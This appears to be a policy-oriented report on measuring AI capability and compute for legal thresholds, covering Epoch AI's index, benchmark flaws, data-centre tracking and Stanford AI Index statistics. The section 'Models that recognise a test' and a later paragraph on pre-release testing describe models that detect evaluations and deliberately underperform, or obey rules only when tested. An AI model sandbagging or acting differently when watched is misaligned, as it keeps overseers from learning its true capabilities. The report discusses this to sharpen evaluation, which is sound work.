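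A combined index stays useful longer than a single benchmark because it can add harder benchmarks as older ones saturate, as long as enough models have been tested on both. FrontierMath alone can't be used to compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one, since the older model would score about zero. The index links the two models through benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

The index has an upper limit too, because Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%. A future model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would have no index value until somebody built harder tests. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

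Perfect scores already cause a technical problem. In November 2026, Epoch changed how it fits the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, using 99.9% instead of 99% raises the capability implied by that one score by 11 points. Other scores dilute the effect, but less so as more benchmarks saturate.

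### The pace of progress

Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record as of early November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. That was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, since a rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have given about 168.

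Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and Epoch AI reported the index value two days later.

Analysts disagree more about how general the acceleration in AI progress was than about whether it happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was generally two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

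Those three results are not independent. One measure was the index itself, another was an index of mathematics tests, most of which are also inputs to the main index, and the third, METR's time horizon, is an input too. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models intensively. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

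An official might use the index to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues tested this use with simulated data. When the pace of progress doubled, their method detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations where none had occurred, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate, not as conclusive evidence.

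### Faulty questions and leaked answers

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarking problems and found weaknesses in how tests are built, used and rewarded. It also noted that regulators increasingly rely on benchmarks. Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarking, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

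Some benchmark questions have wrong answers. In the first version of FrontierMath, the error rate was 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4. If models can't score on faulty questions, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was about 60%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was equivalent to 63% of the valid questions. GPT-6 Astra was tested on a revised version, so part of the apparent jump between March and September came from correcting the test. The errors explain little of the rise since the launch, because the same correction raises the launch score from 5% to only 8%.

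Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. OpenAI released the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) describes this retirement as the most visible case of a wider problem with leaked material and wrong reference answers. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its leakage checks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of questions.

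SWE-bench Verified is still one of the index's 59 benchmarks. It was also one of the two tests on which Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 beat GPT-4.1. The index compares the two models more reliably because it draws on more tests, and it puts Kimi K2 three points ahead.

A larger discrepancy appeared on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, points out that the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have remembered published flaws, or the new ones may have been harder. Either way, 39% is evidence that the model can exploit software flaws.

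Developers can also train a model for the kind of task a benchmark contains without having seen its questions. Epoch has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. This matters for premise 1 because outsiders can often estimate the compute of those models well. A small open model trained for the tests would look like a counterexample to the premise even if it was less capable in general.

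### The effect of the test set-up

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. The higher score cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

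The difference between the two set-ups remained in November, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one, according to the ARC Prize results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on the standard set-up, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

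Testing models with a common set-up makes comparisons between them fairer. But the higher score better shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, because OpenAI's customers could preserve the model's reasoning in the same way. Epoch keeps each model's best score, which is useful for judging what a model can do but may make comparisons less fair, because some models may have been tested with more helpful set-ups than others.

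Chance also affects scores. GPT-5 Pro took the old Tier 4 test twice, once through OpenAI's web application and once through Epoch's usual software. It solved six problems each time, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and eight different problems in total. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used better software, let models compute for longer or tested them on a different subset of problems.

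### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave differently in each. It might give wrong answers in a test for dangerous capabilities when it could answer correctly, or follow rules in a test of its conduct that it would break elsewhere. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model could recognise the style of a test without having seen any of its questions.

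The index cannot distinguish a model that could not answer from one that did not try, because its formula attributes a low score to low capability in both cases. Analysts could look for models that do much worse on one kind of test than their other scores predict. However, the Claude models' low scores on image tests also fit that pattern, and Ho and colleagues attribute them to what Anthropic chose to optimise. An unexpectedly low score on a cybersecurity test would justify further investigation, but would not by itself show whether the model had failed deliberately or was ordinarily specialised in other tasks.

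### Test scores and useful work

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, recommends that benchmark designers define what they want to measure and justify the claim that their test measures it. Most of the tests in Epoch AI's index were not designed to measure whether a model can do a job, and Epoch has found a considerable gap between performance on the tests and the ability to do a job.

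Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The following month, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest index values. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

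Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and set the difficulty based on what earlier models could do instead of what people can do. Developers also train models for the tests. Many benchmarks don't require a model to gather context and use several tools, as real work does.

This is a bigger problem for using the index to predict economic effects than for using it as evidence about risk, since a model can be dangerous without doing a job well. The more relevant gap for the AI Act and SB 53 is that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges in *Domain-specific ECI*. The cyber version adds 34. Epoch adjusts all the specialised versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show that one model is unusually good at hacking, but not how fast hacking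 ability is growing.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. Its 50% time horizon is how long people usually need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A horizon of three hours is easier to interpret than an index value of 150.

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons mostly agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability, and it explained 85% of the variation. The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. If that relationship still held, Claude Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would mean a horizon about 28 times as long, or some 84 hours of human work. This estimate is converted from the index, not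 measured by METR.

A small error in a model's index score produces a large error in its estimated time horizon. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, runs from 159.3 to 165.8 on the index. If the horizon doubles every 5 points, the upper end implies a horizon 2.4 times as long as the lower end. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028, they estimated a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

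Long horizons are also difficult to measure directly. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, testers need some tasks that it usually fails. For a model with a horizon of 84 hours, those tasks would have to take a skilled person more than two working weeks, and someone would have to establish how long people take to complete them. A test without enough such tasks can show that a model's horizon exceeds a certain length, but not by how much. METR's measure can therefore also saturate, and when it does, the index has one fewer informative input.

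### Who pays for the tests and who can see them

OpenAI funded FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company had access to all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. No other developer had this access. OpenAI could in principle have used it to train a model for the test, or to learn which kinds of problem to focus on in training.

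Epoch responded by disclosing the arrangement, withholding the remaining material and reporting scores on the two parts separately. If OpenAI's models benefited from the access, they should do better on the part the company can see. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on that part of Tiers 1–3 and 42% on the withheld part, but on Tier 4 it scored 25% on the visible problems and 55% on the withheld ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems, including five of the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

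These results make a large advantage unlikely, but the withheld sets are too small to rule out a modest one. Tiers 1–3 have only 53 withheld solutions, so a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. Access matters less at a score of 97.6%, because a model with that score must have solved nearly all the withheld problems too, assuming the revised test still withholds a similar share.

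Google DeepMind, an AI developer, also supported the index by funding the paper by Ho and colleagues, and two DeepMind employees were among the authors. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights. Epoch has published the code, so outsiders can check whether a different choice of benchmarks would move Google's models up or down.

### Evidence about premises 1 and 3

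The index provides the capability figures for the comparison that premise 1 depends on. The table lists them beside compute figures that were not inferred from benchmark scores.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index value (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 129.1 (122.9–130.7) |
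| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 (137.4–142.4) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) |

Kimi K2 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet it scored almost 12 points higher, and the intervals around their scores don't overlap. Only the Llama model is above the EU's compute threshold. Both models are open-weight, so a general tendency to train open-weight models for benchmarks would not obviously explain the difference.

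The two models came out a year apart, and better training methods probably account for much of the gap. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. Qwen2.5 72B is harder to reconcile with the premise, because it came out within two months of Llama 3.1 405B and matched it with about a fifth of the compute.

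In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 6 points higher than Kimi K2, but xAI used about 170 times as much compute. The best models' scores rise by that much in less than six months. Compute seems to be a reasonable guide to which of two models from the same period is more capable if the difference in compute is very large, but it is a poor basis for a fixed threshold meant to separate capable models from the rest for years.

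These pairs are strong evidence against the assumption that a model below 10^25 FLOP will be less capable than one above it. To refute the EU's presumption, such reversals would have to happen regularly, and the pairs don't yet show that they do. Suitable pairs are scarce, partly because Epoch AI tests fewer small models than leading ones. The index mostly measures mathematics and programming, whereas a regulator would need the same comparison for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

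Premise 3 is that tests before release reveal what a model can do. Refuting it requires a pre-release result, which the index rarely provides. Epoch sometimes tests a model before release, as it did with GPT-5.4, but most of its scores come afterwards.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show how a developer could miss a capability. A tester with only the standard software would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra could do 63% of the test, when the same model could do nearly all of it. This does not refute the premise, because ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, but a tester could underestimate a dangerous capability in the same way.

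A high score can refute the claim that models cannot do something, once the testers have ruled out leaked answers and faulty grading. But when a model scores low, the test may have been set up poorly or the model may have deliberately underperformed, so the score cannot establish the claim. A developer that cites low scores as evidence of safety therefore also has to show how hard its testers tried to get high ones.

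## Satellite images, permits and chip sales as evidence of computing capacity

A developer can keep a large training run out of the model database by not disclosing it, but the buildings where the run takes place are harder to hide. Epoch AI also keeps datasets on data centres and AI chips, compiled largely from satellite images, permits and financial reports. These datasets can show how much computing a company could do at a site, sometimes years before it trains a model there, but not what it actually did.

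### Data centres and chips

Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 99 sites, mostly in the United States. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the maximum power their computing equipment can draw. Epoch expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.2 GW and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

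As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The world total comes from Epoch's estimates of chip sales, so an error in those estimates would change the coverage figure. An older dataset of more than 500 supercomputers and other chip clusters covered only 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Epoch now directs users to the data-centre dataset instead.

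Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the largest designers have delivered. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Its Nvidia estimates come from dividing the company's AI hardware revenue by estimated chip prices. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI reports that its model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so the Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low. Epoch AI has least confidence in its figures for Amazon's chips.

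Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes a related dataset that divides the chips by owner. It reports that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. The datasets are not fully independent. For example, Epoch's figure for xAI's chips comes from its analysis of xAI's data centres, so agreement between the two would not confirm either figure.

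### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Epoch's analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. External cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

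Permits add details that images cannot show. Backup generators usually run on diesel and pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and power of its generators. Their total power often matches the site's peak demand, although the match is less reliable for the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

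Computing equipment turns electricity into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. Analysts counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha. Each had two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

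The analysts then estimate the number of chips from the power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that one Nvidia GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the power for other computing equipment, and does the work of 2.53 H100s. A building with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 48,000 of these chips, equivalent to about 121,000 H100s. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

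Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but its predictions have been between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data, so comparing the two is an easier test than using new sites would be.

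Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch's model once gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They realised the result was implausible for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders may struggle to check this step.

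### Evidence before the model exists

A data centre takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Satellite images can show the cleared land and foundations before anyone has trained a model there, while benchmarks and model records become available only once a model exists.

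Stargate, a $500 billion project involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, shows how early this evidence can become available. By April 2026, images showed foundation work at sites in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected would be complete in late 2028. The project's seven sites would together have the equivalent of 20 million H100s, about as much AI computing capacity as the world had at the end of 2025. Officials could have used these projections more than two years in advance to help judge whether a compute threshold would still cover only a few leading models in 2028.

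Projections are less certain than observations of finished buildings. Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025. OpenAI planned to expand its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 GW but withdrew from the expansion, and Microsoft made a deal with the builder for an adjacent 900 MW site. A projection that included the expansion would have been roughly right about the amount of capacity but wrong about who would use it.

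### Corrections to published estimates

Epoch AI has also corrected estimates of current capacity. On 17 April 2026, it reported that Abilene was operating at 0.6 GW. A post by Oracle then implied that only 200 MW of IT power was running, or about 0.3 GW including cooling and other overheads. Epoch halved its figure within a week and moved the expected date for reaching 0.6 GW from 1 April to late May.

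Earlier that month, Epoch AI had reduced its estimate of the final capacity of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. An industry expert had told Epoch that one building was not for AI and that five others did not contain the chips it had attributed to them.

An accurate estimate of a data center's power does not guarantee an accurate estimate of its computing capacity. On 6 November, Epoch cut its capacity estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site in China from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The cut came solely from revised assumptions about which chips were inside, and the power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

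### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show which model a company trained there. Companies use these sites to run experiments, train models and serve customers, and Epoch's estimates of each developer's capacity combine all three uses. Capacity is also a weak indicator of how capable the resulting model is, since even training compute is only a rough one.

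Leasing makes it harder to link capacity to a developer. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and they often keep secret who rents which site. Epoch therefore relies partly on the companies' statements. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is based on OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 GW, and a separate calculation from reported cloud spending gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

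The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. Epoch's main source for Anthropic's capacity is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year.

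Some sites are difficult to find or measure. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, but one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, enough for a training run above the EU's threshold. Epoch also expects to miss many sites below 100 MW.

Coverage of China has improved. Epoch AI now publishes estimates for named Chinese sites, whereas the older dataset left Chinese systems unnamed and rounded their figures. One named site is Huawei's in Horinger, which has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But permits are not available everywhere, and Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China, so a Chinese developer may have more capacity than the ownership figures indicate.

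### Checking a declared training run

An estimate of a site's capacity allows a rough check on a provider's declared training compute. Suppose a provider says it trained a model for 90 days at a site where Epoch estimates there are 100,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the run achieves 35% of it:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

This is a central estimate. An upper bound has to allow for the possibility that the provider used the site more efficiently or that the site is larger than it looks. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

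| Change in assumptions | Possible compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation is 50%, the top of the typical range | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| Chips run at an H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| The site has 1.4 times as many chips as estimated | 1.1 × 10^27 |

The 8-bit speed matters because Epoch believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than longer ones.

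A declaration of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would fail the check, because even 140,000 chips running at full 8-bit speed for all 90 days could do only 2.2 × 10^27. Either the declared compute, location or duration would be wrong, or the provider would also have used hardware somewhere else.

However, a provider trying to avoid legal duties would declare too little compute, and an upper bound cannot reveal that. It might declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, which the site could perform in three days at the speed and utilisation in the first calculation. Satellite images would not show whether the chips spent the other 87 days on the same model, on other models or on customers' requests.

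The check could confirm a low declaration if the provider never had enough chips to reach the threshold. But under the original assumptions, about 3,700 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and if they were H100s, they would need only about 5 MW. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as many chips and 53 MW, and Epoch could still miss a site that small. An analyst would therefore need to know about all the capacity the provider could rent, including at small sites.

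For the largest developers, the bound is too loose to be useful. OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could have performed about 9.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, assuming 35% utilisation and 8-bit speed. That is nearly 19 times the compute of the largest known training run, so any plausible declaration would fall below the bound.

An honest declaration can also appear to contradict Epoch's data. Epoch usually counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, but a developer may spread a run over several more distant sites, and a bound based on only one of them would be too low. An error in Epoch's data could also hide a real contradiction. For a few days in April, its figure for Abilene would have given a bound twice as high as the corrected one.

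### Calls for the EU to verify compute

In an open letter in November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute use and evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. The letter argues that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

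Epoch's data could help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, decide which companies to question. But detecting an understated figure would take records of which chips were used for a model and for how long. Leasing could help, because the cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI or Anthropic should have its own records of how many it supplied and when. Those records would give a much tighter upper bound on computing use than satellite images, though they would not show what the developer used the chips for. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that their parent companies own, so for them the AI Office would usually have no outside supplier's records to compare.

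## Yearly statistics in the Stanford AI Index

Many of Epoch AI's figures also appear in the AI Index, a yearly report from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Besides models and chips, the Index covers topics such as company adoption, AI incidents, legislation and public opinion. Most of its data comes from other organisations, so a figure's value as evidence depends on how the original source collected it and how old it was when the Index came out.

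### How an edition is put together

A small team at Stanford compiles the report under a steering committee of 18 academics and industry experts. The ninth and latest edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), came out on 13 April 2026, and *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) summarised its main findings the same day. The report's counts of notable models come from Epoch AI, its company adoption figures from the consulting firm McKinsey, and its incident counts from two public databases. Its benchmark scores come from leaderboards and developers.

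The Index team also produces some of its own figures. To count papers on responsible AI, it searches six conferences for keywords such as "red teaming", checks the most ambiguous matches by hand and screens the rest with a language model. It also estimated the carbon emissions from training 52 models, using the number of chips and the training time. Many of those inputs come from Epoch AI, so even some of the Index's own figures depend on Epoch's data.

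### How old the figures are

The appendix and footnotes give dates for many of the figures. The table shows three of these figures, with the age of each counted from the end of the period it describes.

| Figure in the 2026 edition | Period it describes | Age on 13 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% of organisations use AI | 25 June to 29 July 2025 | 258 days |
| 362 recorded AI incidents | The year 2025 | 103 days |
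| Best score of 31.3% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | End of 2025 | 103 days |

Some figures are much older. The report's maps of how well countries protect privacy and prevent discrimination in AI draw on a survey that researchers completed between November 2023 and February 2024, more than two years before publication.

The figures also age until the next edition replaces them. By early December 2026, the adoption survey was 16 months old. California's first review of SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. If the officials preparing it take their statistics from the Index, they will mostly be using data from 2025.

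Yearly updates are too slow for tracking capabilities. Stanford HAI wrote that the best models still failed about two in three problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. That was already slightly out of date in April, because GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% in March, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected test. An official who relied on the Index that autumn would have badly underestimated models' mathematical ability.

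### Figures that change between editions

Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so Stanford HAI warns that the AI Index's model counts for past years may not match those in the previous edition. Counts of incidents and job advertisements may also change between editions. Comparing years within one edition avoids this problem, but the model count for the most recent year may be too low because Epoch has had less time to find models from that year.

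The 2026 edition seems to have changed after its launch. A footnote dates the snapshot of Epoch's data to 22 April, nine days after publication. Unless that date is a mistake, the team updated the chapter without fully revising its text. The chapter is inconsistent about whether the number of notable models grew in 2025. Its overview reports fewer than in 2024, but its charts of how developers release their models show 102 for 2025 and 98 for 2024. The charts may omit models that Epoch has not categorised, so the true total for 2024 could be higher.

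Changes in what a leaderboard includes can also look like changes in AI. In the 2025 edition, the top models on one leaderboard invented information in 1.3–2.9% of their document summaries, compared with 1.8–5.4% in the 2026 edition. The two editions list different models, so the higher range does not show that models got worse.

Compiling so many figures also creates opportunities for error. Lynch gives AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates as 54%, while the report gives 64%. According to the report's chapter on responsible AI, developers released over 90% of notable industry models without training code. According to the chapter on research, 93 of the 102 notable models came from industry, and 81 of the 102 were released without training code. Even if all 81 were industry models, they would make up only 87% of the industry total. An official should therefore check a figure in the original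 dataset before basing a decision on it.

### Falling disclosure

The AI Index also reports the results of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard of how much developers publish about their models. The scorecard covers what goes into building a model (such as data, labour and compute), the model itself (including its capabilities and risks), and what happens after release. It divides these three stages into 15 topics and gives each developer a percentage for each topic and an overall score out of 100.

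The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Stanford HAI does not say whether both averages cover the same developers and questions. Different developers probably don't explain the whole fall, since the 2025 average would still be only 48 without the three lowest scorers. Different questions could explain more of it.

The scores on compute matter most for legal thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0%, and Google and xAI scored 11%. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored 100%. The companies most likely to have models above the thresholds were therefore among those that disclosed least about compute.

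When developers disclose less, other public datasets become less reliable. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks they probably understate the real growth because leading developers have stopped reporting theirs. Without parameter counts, Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are also less certain. When developers withhold training code, outsiders have more difficulty reproducing results and checking safety claims.

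Disclosure is especially poor for safety tests. The report shows which results the developers of seven leading models published on nine common capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. Each group has 63 possible results. Developers published 36 of the capability results but only five of the safety results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. They also run internal tests but seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

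This makes it hard to check premise 3, that tests before release reveal what a model can do, because the Index cannot include pre-release results that developers never published.

### Incident counts

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors review each submission, and many of the cases come from journalists. Stanford HAI notes that the database favours English-language media and highly visible incidents.

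The number of recorded incidents is the number that happened multiplied by the share that reached the database. The 55% rise in recorded incidents could mean that 55% more incidents happened, or that the same number happened but the share that reached the database rose from, say, 10% to 15.5%.

The OECD's incident database also shows a sharp rise. It collects incidents automatically from news in several languages and recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. But both databases depend on news coverage, so growing press interest in AI could raise their counts.

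A survey of companies is a better check because it does not depend on press coverage. McKinsey and the AI Index team asked organisations outside China whether they had experienced an AI incident, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected companies but did not spread to a larger share of companies. The evidence is weak because few organisations reported any incidents, and companies may not notice or admit to all of them.

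Most of the recorded incidents may also have little to do with the risks the compute thresholds are meant to address. The report's three examples are hateful posts by xAI's chatbot Grok, scams that used fake videos of a Chinese actor, and fake websites that imitated a fabric retailer. All three caused harm, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

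### Adoption figures

Adoption matters to the EU's rules because the Commission can consider a model's market reach when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk. The Index's headline adoption figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, and in the same paragraph puts adoption in the United States at 28.3%. The first figure comes from an American survey of people aged 18 to 64, though it could be mistaken for a global average. The second comes from Microsoft's usage data for the second half of 2025. The two estimates for the same country therefore differ widely. A survey may count people who have only tried a chatbot, and one company's usage data may miss people who use other companies' products.

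The 88% figure for organisations comes from an online McKinsey survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries. An organisation counts as using AI if it uses it in at least one business function, so a bank where only the marketing team uses AI counts as much as one that uses it everywhere. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents said their organisation was using AI agents at scale.

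The sample also overrepresents large companies, since 38% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Suppose that 90% of such companies use AI but only 40% of smaller ones do. A sample with 38% large companies would then give an adoption rate of 59%. If large companies were only 1% of all companies, the true rate would be about 40%. McKinsey weights the responses by each country's share of the world economy, which does not correct for company size.

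Surveys like this are more useful for tracking trends, if the questions and the mix of respondents stay similar. A regulator interested in market reach would do better to ask providers how many users they have.

### Doubts about benchmarks

In the AI Index, Stanford HAI acknowledges that tests become saturated, that questions leak and that some models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported. It nevertheless assumes that the scores companies report are accurate. This assumption makes it possible to cover many benchmarks, but it also means that the Index can include inflated scores that Stanford HAI has not checked.

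The report warns, citing Truong and colleagues, that up to 42% of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid, but this may be an error. The accompanying chart labels the values "Precision@50", which usually means the share of genuine faults among the 50 questions that a method ranked as most likely to be faulty. If the label has its usual meaning here, the 42% describes only those 50 questions and not the whole benchmark.

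The wording of capability claims can also mislead. According to the report, performance on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to close to 100% in a year. These figures are percentages of a human baseline, not the share of tasks solved. The best score given elsewhere in the report is 76.8%, so even the best model failed nearly a quarter of the tasks.

Several of the main findings rely on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on which of two answers is better. According to the report, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from scores of 1,503 and 1,464, but a percentage means little on this scale because its zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would leave the ranking and the differences unchanged but raise the percentage lead to 8.4%.

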